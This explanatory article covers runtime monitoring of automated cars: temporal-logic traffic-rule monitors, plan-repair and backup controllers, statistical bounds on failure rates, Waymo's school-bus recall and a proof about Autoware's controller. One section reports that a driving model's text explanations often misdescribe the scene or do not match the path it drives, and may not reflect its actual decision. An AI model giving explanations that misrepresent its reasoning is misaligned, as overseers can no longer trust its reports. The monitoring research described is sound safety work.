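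This fits the researchers' explanation that Autoware often expected slow, gradual lane changes and braked too late when the other vehicle moved quickly. Autoware also generally did better with lidar (laser distance sensors) alone than with lidar and cameras together. The researchers suspect that errors in the camera's object detection disturbed the combined result. In one example, both cars were travelling at 20 km/h when the front car braked as hard as it could, and they report a collision only with the combined sensors.

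Each scenario creates the situation it is meant to test, so "not applicable" should rarely arise. Autoware usually keeps a longer distance than the two seconds the standard prescribes, so the researchers timed the appearance of the obstacle or the braking car to get the prescribed distance. The results therefore show that Autoware can fail to avoid a preventable collision, but not how often it would get into such a situation on the road. Later work on Autoware, such as *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), also checks simulated runs against a formally verified model.

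### Twenty systems in a Chinese competition

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, monitored full-size cars in real time at a national competition in China. Twenty automated driving systems from research institutions drove 15 urban scenarios on real roads, among virtual vehicles and pedestrians. The monitor, installed in the boot, received the paths of the car and the virtual traffic and reported violations.

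The rules did not come from formulas written by experts. Jian and colleagues consider these too laborious to write, to keep up to date and to extend to complex traffic. They used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to turn the law into requirements in plain text, and did so in steps:

1. They collected four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard and split them into 310 provisions, each for one kind of situation.
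2. They drew up a catalogue of 227 tags for traffic situations, such as "T-intersection".
3. The language model decided for every provision which tags it mentions.
4. In a given scene, the program selects the provisions whose tags are all present.
5. The language model rewrites each selected provision as something the car must do or must not do.

The fourth step decides which rules apply. Suppose the stop-line provision has the tags "junction" and "stop sign". On a motorway neither tag is present, so the program does not select the provision. This serves much the same purpose as the trigger domains of Yu and colleagues, and it prevents a provision on stop signs from passing on a motorway. But the program does not log a "not applicable" verdict that someone could compare with a map.

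The tags are therefore as important as the requirements. In a test against tags that people had assigned, the language model found 95% of the correct tags on average, and 76% of the tags it chose were correct. Its combined score was 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the best of the other methods tested.

A missing tag makes a provision apply in too many scenes and causes nuisance failures, while an extra tag makes it apply in too few. Jian and colleagues found that without special training the model often added "intersection" to provisions that only mention traffic lights. Such a provision would not apply at a light between junctions, so a car that ran a red light there would get no verdict. The lower figure, 76%, concerns extra tags, so a monitor that used the model's tags without correction would be more likely to miss triggers than to raise nuisance failures.

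They also compared the requirements with versions written by people, for 896 combinations of tags. The word-overlap score was 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, roughly twice that of the best alternative. This is progress, but word overlap is a weak test of requirements meant for a monitor. "Keep at least 50 metres" and "keep at least 100 metres" differ by one word, yet a car 70 metres behind another would pass the first and fail the second.

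In the field test, more than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, to oncoming traffic at junctions without lights or to pedestrians on marked crossings. Seventeen (85%) made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double yellow lines, changing lanes over solid white lines or driving on top of dashed lines for too long. Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate. If they looked only at the violations it reported, their check rules out false alarms but not missed violations.

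These numbers are shares of systems, not of occasions, so the same 85% could come from very different driving, depending on how often the rule applied. The table assumes that all systems are equally good and that each occasion is independent:

| Times the rule applied to each system | Failure rate per occasion that leads to 85% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 15 | 12% |
| 50 | 4% |

Rules on lane markings also apply far more often than the duty to yield, so the lower share for yielding does not mean the systems were better at it.

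Comparing systems on a shared course is fairer than comparing them in public traffic because every system faced the same 15 scenarios. But the virtual vehicles start moving when triggered. A car that got stuck before a pedestrian crossing would never have had to yield there. Without a not-applicable verdict, that car looks as lawful as one that waited for the pedestrian.

Twenty systems are also a small sample. If they had been chosen at random from a larger group, 17 of 20 would give a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97% for the share in that group. They were competition entries, so this range doesn't carry over to commercial robotaxis. The 2025 OnSite challenge had the same format, with 20 teams and 15 scenarios, and produced nearly three hours of recordings. If this was the same competition, each system drove for about nine minutes.

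Jian and colleagues also designed the scenarios to provoke violations, using situations in which human drivers often break the law. No human drivers took the same course, so the results do not show whether the systems drove worse than people.

Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems treat other road users as objects to avoid, without accounting for who has priority. That would explain the failures to yield, but the monitor recorded only paths. A car that detected the pedestrian too late, or predicted that the pedestrian would wait, would follow the same path. To find the cause, someone would have to run the same checks on what each system perceived and planned.

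### Comparing the designs

The missing trigger counts would have been easy to collect. The scene-graph monitors could have run `F hasStop` alongside the stop-sign rule, and the traffic-light monitor could have logged the car's distance from the line at every change to amber. Jian and colleagues' program already selects the provisions for each scene, so it would only have to store the selection.

| Experiment | Data | When it checks | Treatment of triggers | What the numbers can bear |
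|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esterle and colleagues | Predicted movements | Before the drive | No count | Which plans keep three rules |
| Zapridou and colleagues | Simulator's true values | Online, with simulated time paused | No value while the cruise control is off | A comparison of two controller settings |
| Aniculaesei and Elhajji | Simulated camera and lidar | Online | No count | The monitor's speed and detection range, but not its judgement in the dilemma zone |
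| Schallau and colleagues | Motion capture and the cars' own messages | Offline | A label for the situation in each segment | Where and why these cars failed |
| Scene-graph monitors | Simulator's true values | Twice per simulated second | No count; first violation per route only | That all three systems break several rules, but not how often |
| Autoware checker (JAIST) | Simulator's true values and Autoware's decisions | Offline | Each scenario creates its own trigger | That avoidable collisions occur, but not how often on the road |
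| Jian and colleagues | Paths of real cars and virtual traffic | Online | Selects rules by scene; reports the share of systems that failed | That these violations were common among the 20 entries, but not the rate per occasion |

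## What checking only at runtime cannot establish

Even with the right formula and accurate data, a monitor reports a violation only after it has happened, and only on the drives it observed. Other components and methods, such as a backup controller or a mathematical proof, can make up for some of these limits, but each has drawbacks and relies on assumptions.

### Verdicts that come too late

The stop-line monitor outputs "false" only when the car crosses the line, even if stopping in time became impossible well before that. At 50 km/h, a car braking hard at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop, so the verdict can come nearly a second after the violation became unavoidable. Braking when the verdict arrives would make things worse, because the car would stop 12 metres past the line, probably in the middle of the junction.

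A monitor can gain time by checking the plan instead of the drive, as Esterle and colleagues did. *REDriver* describes a runtime enforcement system that also repairs the plan. It sits between the planning and control modules of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and works in four steps:

1. It combines the planned path with the predicted movements of other road users and the predicted colour of the traffic light. The result is a trace of the next few seconds.
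2. It calculates the margin by which this trace keeps a rule written in signal temporal logic.
3. If the margin is below a threshold, it finds the first step where this happens and the planned quantity, such as speed or position, that affects the margin most.
4. It changes that quantity and sends the repaired plan to the control module.

In one example, a car approaches a light that will turn red. The plan puts it 8.15 metres before the stop line after six seconds and 0.75 metres past the line after eight. The rule takes effect two metres before the line, so the margin after six seconds is 6.15 metres. This is below the example's threshold of 10, so the system moves the planned position at that step back by 7.7 metres. Apollo keeps producing new plans, and the system checks each one.

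The researchers tested it in a simulator on three junction scenarios in which Apollo was known to break the traffic-light rules. They ran each scenario 100 times at each of 13 thresholds. The table gives the number of lawful runs out of 100.

| Scenario | Apollo alone | With repairs, best threshold | With repairs, highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 96 | 24 |
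| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 39 |

The gains in the first two scenarios are far too large to be chance, even though the researchers picked the best threshold from the same runs. The gain at the T-junction could be chance. Heavy traffic there often triggered Apollo's own stop command, which overrides the plan. At the other two junctions, Apollo was too cautious and sometimes stopped at a green light although it had room to pass. The repairs made it drive on, so enforcement does not always mean braking. The checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12.

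A repaired plan is lawful only if the predictions come true. The system also assumes that the sensor data is accurate and that the control module will carry out the plan. The Simplex architecture, an older design for complex software in general, does not rely on the main controller. It keeps a simpler controller in reserve, and a monitor switches to it while it can still prevent the violation.

For the stop line, let d be the distance to the line, v the speed, b the braking rate that the backup can count on and T the time until the next check. The car may keep its speed until then only if

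`d ≥ v·T + v²/(2b)`

At 50 km/h, with b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds, the limit is 20.7 metres before the line. If the car reaches that point without braking, the backup takes over and stops it at the line. A car that brakes normally, at 4 m/s², starts braking 24 metres before the line and never triggers the backup.

This monitor has to detect the line much earlier than the stop-line rule does. The approach zone in the formula is shorter than a car, so `a` becomes true when it is already too late to stop from 50 km/h. The backup therefore needs its own trigger, for example from the map. The log should also include the backup's takeovers, because otherwise the stop-line monitor records a plain pass for a car that would have rolled through without the backup.

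### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time if the monitor only writes a log, but it can cause a crash if the monitor controls the brakes. Suppose a false alarm makes a car at 50 km/h brake at 8 m/s² while another car follows ten metres behind at the same speed. The following driver reacts after one second and brakes just as hard, but still hits the car in front at about 28 km/h.

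Whether an alarm justifies braking depends on the probability p that it is real. Let H be the harm of a violation that nobody prevents and C the harm of a needless intervention. Intervening is worthwhile if p·H is greater than (1 − p)·C, or equivalently if

`p > C / (C + H)`

If a needless emergency stop does a tenth as much harm as running a stop line, intervening does more good than harm only when p, the probability that an alarm is real, is above 9%. Suppose a car would run one line in 1,000, and the monitor catches every such case but also raises an alarm at one in 200 of the other lines. It then produces about five false alarms for each real one, so p is 17% and intervening is worthwhile. If engineers improve the car until it would run only one line in 10,000, the same monitor produces about 50 false alarms for each real one. That lowers p to 2%, so a backup that helped the earlier version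 now does more harm than good.

The experiments with *REDriver* show a similar effect. At the single-direction junction, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans the system changed from 4% to 43%, and the number of lawful runs fell from 96 to 35. Many good plans have a margin of exactly 1, so the system treated them as dangerous at the higher threshold.

A gentler backup would reduce the harm of each false alarm. If the car in the example brakes at only 2 m/s², the following car closes the gap by little more than a metre. But a backup that brakes this gently has to start 48 metres before the line, before a driver braking normally would begin, so it would override the driving system at almost every stop. A reasonable compromise is for the monitor to request a new plan from the planner at an early sign of trouble and brake hard only at the last moment.

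### Episodes the monitor has not seen

A clean record covers only the episodes in it. Suppose a car fails at each stop line with probability p, independently each time. The chance that it passes n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
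|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. To show that a car fails at fewer than one line in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

Trips with a "not applicable" verdict add nothing to n, and neither do pending episodes. In the earlier example, 40 of the fleet's 1,000 trips included a stop line. If the cars had passed on all 40, the bound would be 7.2%. Counting all 1,000 trips as passes would give 0.3%, which is too low by a factor of 24.

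The same kind of calculation works when there are failures. The fleet in the example failed on 2 of 40 trips, and its next software version failed on 1 of 10. The lower and upper bounds on the failure rate are 0.9% and 14.9% for the earlier version, and 0.5% and 39% for the next. These ranges overlap so much that the counts do not show which version is better.

The formula assumes that episodes are independent, which is rarely true of driving. A thousand passes might come from 25 junctions on the same few routes. If the car's success depends mainly on the junction, for instance on how visible the sign is, the effective sample size is closer to 25 than to 1,000. The bound on the share of junctions where the car fails is then 11%, assuming the 25 were chosen at random. Passes in summer are also weak evidence about driving in snow. The bound covers only failures that the monitor can detect.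 If the monitor misses half of all failures because of perception errors, the bound on all failures is twice as high.

Engineers can collect triggers faster by choosing routes with many stop lines or by simulating approaches to stop lines. Simulation easily produces 30,000 episodes, but the bound then applies to the simulated car on simulated roads. Neither method finds failures in situations nobody thought to include.

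### Evidence about an earlier software version

A clean record is also evidence only about the software that produced it. After an update, n strictly starts again from zero.

In the recall report for its school-bus problem, which NHTSA published in December 2025, Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts the intentions of other road users. The features for not holding up priority vehicles were older, but they made some cars drive past a stopped school bus only after the change. Any pass verdicts at school buses before the release would have been genuine, but they were not evidence about the new software. Engineers cannot easily decide which old results still apply after an update, because it is hard to foresee that a change to prediction will affect behaviour at school buses.

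A monitor can check a new release from the first mile because the traffic rule stays the same when the software changes. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known incident on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. All affected cars had the corrected software by 17 November, eight weeks later. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 citations and no collisions.

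On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said every affected car had the software fix. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, adds that the total number of incidents is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

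Incidents continued after the fix, but the share that occurred after it does not show whether it helped. The faulty release was on most of the cars for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost 51 weeks passed between the fix and the query. If the regulator's count covers that whole period and the cars met school buses equally often every week, about 85% of the incidents would fall after the November date even if the fix had no effect. If the fix cut the weekly number by four fifths, just over half would still fall after that date. School holidays and changes in fleet size would shift these figures.

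The missing number is how often the cars met a stopped school bus. A monitor could count these encounters with a rule of the same shape as the stop-line rule:

`G(bus → (¬pass W signals_off))`

Here `bus` becomes true when the car encounters a school bus with active signals, `pass` means the car drives past it, and `signals_off` means the signals are no longer active. The failure rate per encounter before and after 17 November would show whether the fix worked. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure, which may be feasible for a large fleet. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

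NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident after the fix that involved a person as well as the software. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, and this one case does not explain the others.

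The system that a monitor checks therefore includes the people who advise the car. A new assistant, a different wording of the question or a worse video connection could change the failure rate without any software update. The monitor also needs its own source for `bus`. If it had used the assistant's answer in this case, it would have reported "not applicable" when the car drove past extended stop arms.

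### Lawful driving for the wrong reasons

Suppose a car stops at a stop line because it has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. The monitor correctly outputs a pass, and the trace is the same as if the car had recognised the sign. On a cloudy day, with no shadow, the car would roll through. The formulas omit rules about what a driver intends or notices because position and speed data cannot show whether the driver followed them, but some newer driving systems state their reasons in words.

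Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take in camera images and produce both a planned path and a short text explaining it. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined whether a monitor can use this text as a specification. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Each path covers 6.4 seconds.

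People first judged whether each text was reliable, meaning that it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third of the texts failed. Most of these contained a false or unsupported claim about the scene, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the 75 texts about keeping in lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

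Of the 50 unreliable texts, 42 came with a path that the annotators considered safe. A monitor that checks only whether the path is dangerous would normally raise no alarm in these cases, even though the model misjudged the scene or gave an incoherent reason.

For the 100 reliable texts, the researchers checked whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. It did not in 26 cases. They then built three kinds of monitor to detect this automatically:

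- The simplest matches fixed phrases in the text with labels for the path, such as "turn left".
- The second gives the text and the path's coordinates to an AI model, which scores how well they agree.
- The third also gives that model the car's position relative to the centre of its lane, taken from a detailed map.

On bends, lane position is needed to judge whether a car moved left or right. In one scene, the text described a slight move to the left around a rubbish bin. The car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left, but its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of its original heading because the lane curved right.

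The table gives the scores, with ranges where the researchers tried four AI models as judges. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of inconsistent pairs the monitor finds, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns count alarms on the 9 paths people labelled unsafe and on the 91 they labelled safe.

| Monitor | F1 for inconsistency | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) |
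|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | 0.38 | 2 | 20 |
| AI model with coordinates | 0.56–0.62 | 5–6 | 28–44 |
| AI model with lane position | 0.65–0.82 | 7 | 18–38 |
| Following distance only, without the text | – | 4 | 33 |

The best monitor found 21 of the 26 inconsistent pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent ones. It is much weaker as a safety alarm, since only 7 of its 25 alarms concerned an unsafe path. Better AI models would not make it a much better safety alarm. Even a perfect consistency monitor would flag 19 safe paths, because many departures from the stated manoeuvre are harmless, and would miss the two unsafe paths that matched their texts.

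The alarm threshold determines what the monitor is good for. At the strictest setting, 77–88% of the alarms from the monitors with lane position were correct, but they found only 27–42% of the inconsistent pairs. Yu, Feng and Elbaum consider this suitable for a disruptive reaction such as a fallback manoeuvre. At the loosest setting, the AI-based monitors found at least 88% of the inconsistent pairs, but fewer than half of their alarms were correct, which makes them suitable only for marking plans for later review. For one AI model, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of inconsistent pairs found from 88% to 60%.

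Speed is also a problem, because the driving model makes a new plan ten times a second. With lane position, one AI model needed 3.75 seconds per check and another needed about 30 seconds. The only model that came close to keeping up had the lowest F1 of the four, 0.65, and the most false alarms.

The monitors also depend on people to remove the unreliable texts first, which nobody can do in a moving car. A text may also be an after-the-fact explanation that had no influence on the decision. Yu, Feng and Elbaum cite an experiment in which changing the text of Alpamayo 1.5 changed its driving, but changing the text of another model, ORION, did not. For a model like ORION, comparing the text with the path reveals little about why the car drove as it did. Nobody has yet tested whether acting on these alarms makes driving safer.

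### What a proof at design time adds

Like model checking, a proof covers every run that a model allows, and the stop-line rule needs only a short proof. Let d be the distance to the line, v the speed and b the braking rate that the car can always achieve. The controller chooses an acceleration a, which is never below −b, and keeps it for at most T seconds. It may choose any value after which the car can still stop in time, which means that at the end of the step

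`v² ≤ 2b·d`

Assume that this also holds at the start. While the car moves, d − v²/(2b) changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), which is never positive. So if it is at least zero at the end of a step, it was at least zero throughout that step. The condition therefore holds at every moment of the approach. At the line, d is zero, so v must be zero as well, and the car can reach the line only at a standstill.

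The proof also justifies the backup controller. Braking at exactly b keeps the quantity constant, so the backup can always stop the car in time if it takes over before the condition fails. A monitor that checks the condition before each step therefore gives its verdict while the car can still stop.

The guarantee holds only if the real car matches the model. If the backup is designed to brake at 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3, a car at 50 km/h that starts to brake at the last permitted moment crosses the line at about 32 km/h. The car can also cross the line if the map puts the line in the wrong place. The controller's code may also differ from the model.

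*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, by Daisuke Ishii of JAIST, tackles this last gap. In Autoware, a controller turns a planned path, given as a series of target points, into steering and acceleration commands. Its full code is too complicated to prove correct, so Ishii adapted a simpler model of a robot that drives towards one target. In this model, the car stays at the origin and the target, at the point (x, y), moves towards it:

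`x′ = v(ky − 1)`, `y′ = −vkx`, `v′ = a`

Here x is the distance ahead, y the distance to the left and k the curvature of the car's path, which is one divided by the turning radius. The model does not contain Autoware's method for choosing k and a. Instead, it allows any choice that meets certain conditions. For steering, the main one is

`|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε`

where ε is the tolerated position error. For a target ten metres ahead and one metre to the left, the exact arc has a radius of 50.5 metres. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres, the condition allows radii from about 42 to 63 metres. Similar conditions ensure that the car has enough room left to reach the target speed.

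Ishii proved two properties with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. First, if the conditions hold, the car always stays within a narrow band around the arc, and its speed is within the target range whenever it is close to the target. Second, as long as the car is moving and the target is ahead, some sequence of commands will take it to the target.

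A monitor then checked recordings of the real Autoware code running in two simulators to see whether the code's commands met the conditions. Ishii generated 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and cut the recordings into windows, each ending when the car reaches or misses its first target. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

| Result of the window | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
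|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions of the proof not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Met all conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The first row works like a "not applicable" verdict, because the proof does not cover these windows. Among the rest, the controller met the conditions in about 93% and 87% of cases. The proof gives no guarantee for the windows where it did not, but the monitor identifies them.

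No window that met the conditions missed its target at any tolerance Ishii tried. The proof shows only that some sequence of commands reaches the target, not that Autoware will choose it, so this result is statistical evidence. The simple simulator gave roughly 2,300 such windows, which would put the miss rate below 0.13% if they were independent. But the windows overlap and come from only 156 recorded tasks, and using 156 as the sample size raises the bound to 1.9%.

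Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one produced no recording because planning or control failed. The percentages exclude these tasks, so the table covers only the drives on which Autoware worked well enough to produce a recording.

The tolerance also affects how informative the result is. With a position tolerance of 0.05 metres, the share of windows that met the conditions and reached the target fell to 64% and 44%. Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s.

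The model also assumes that the car moves like a bicycle whose wheels never slip and that its measured position is correct. It assumes control steps of at most 0.03 seconds, the longest that Ishii observed, although Autoware's settings allow 0.06. It limits acceleration and braking to 1.5 m/s², so the guarantee does not hold during an emergency stop, when the car brakes harder than that.

Ishii's monitor ran on recordings, but it needs little enough computation to run in a moving car, where a violated condition could trigger a backup controller. The proof does not cover collisions or traffic rules. A car can satisfy every condition while accurately following a planned path that crosses a stop line without stopping, so the stop-line monitor is still necessary.
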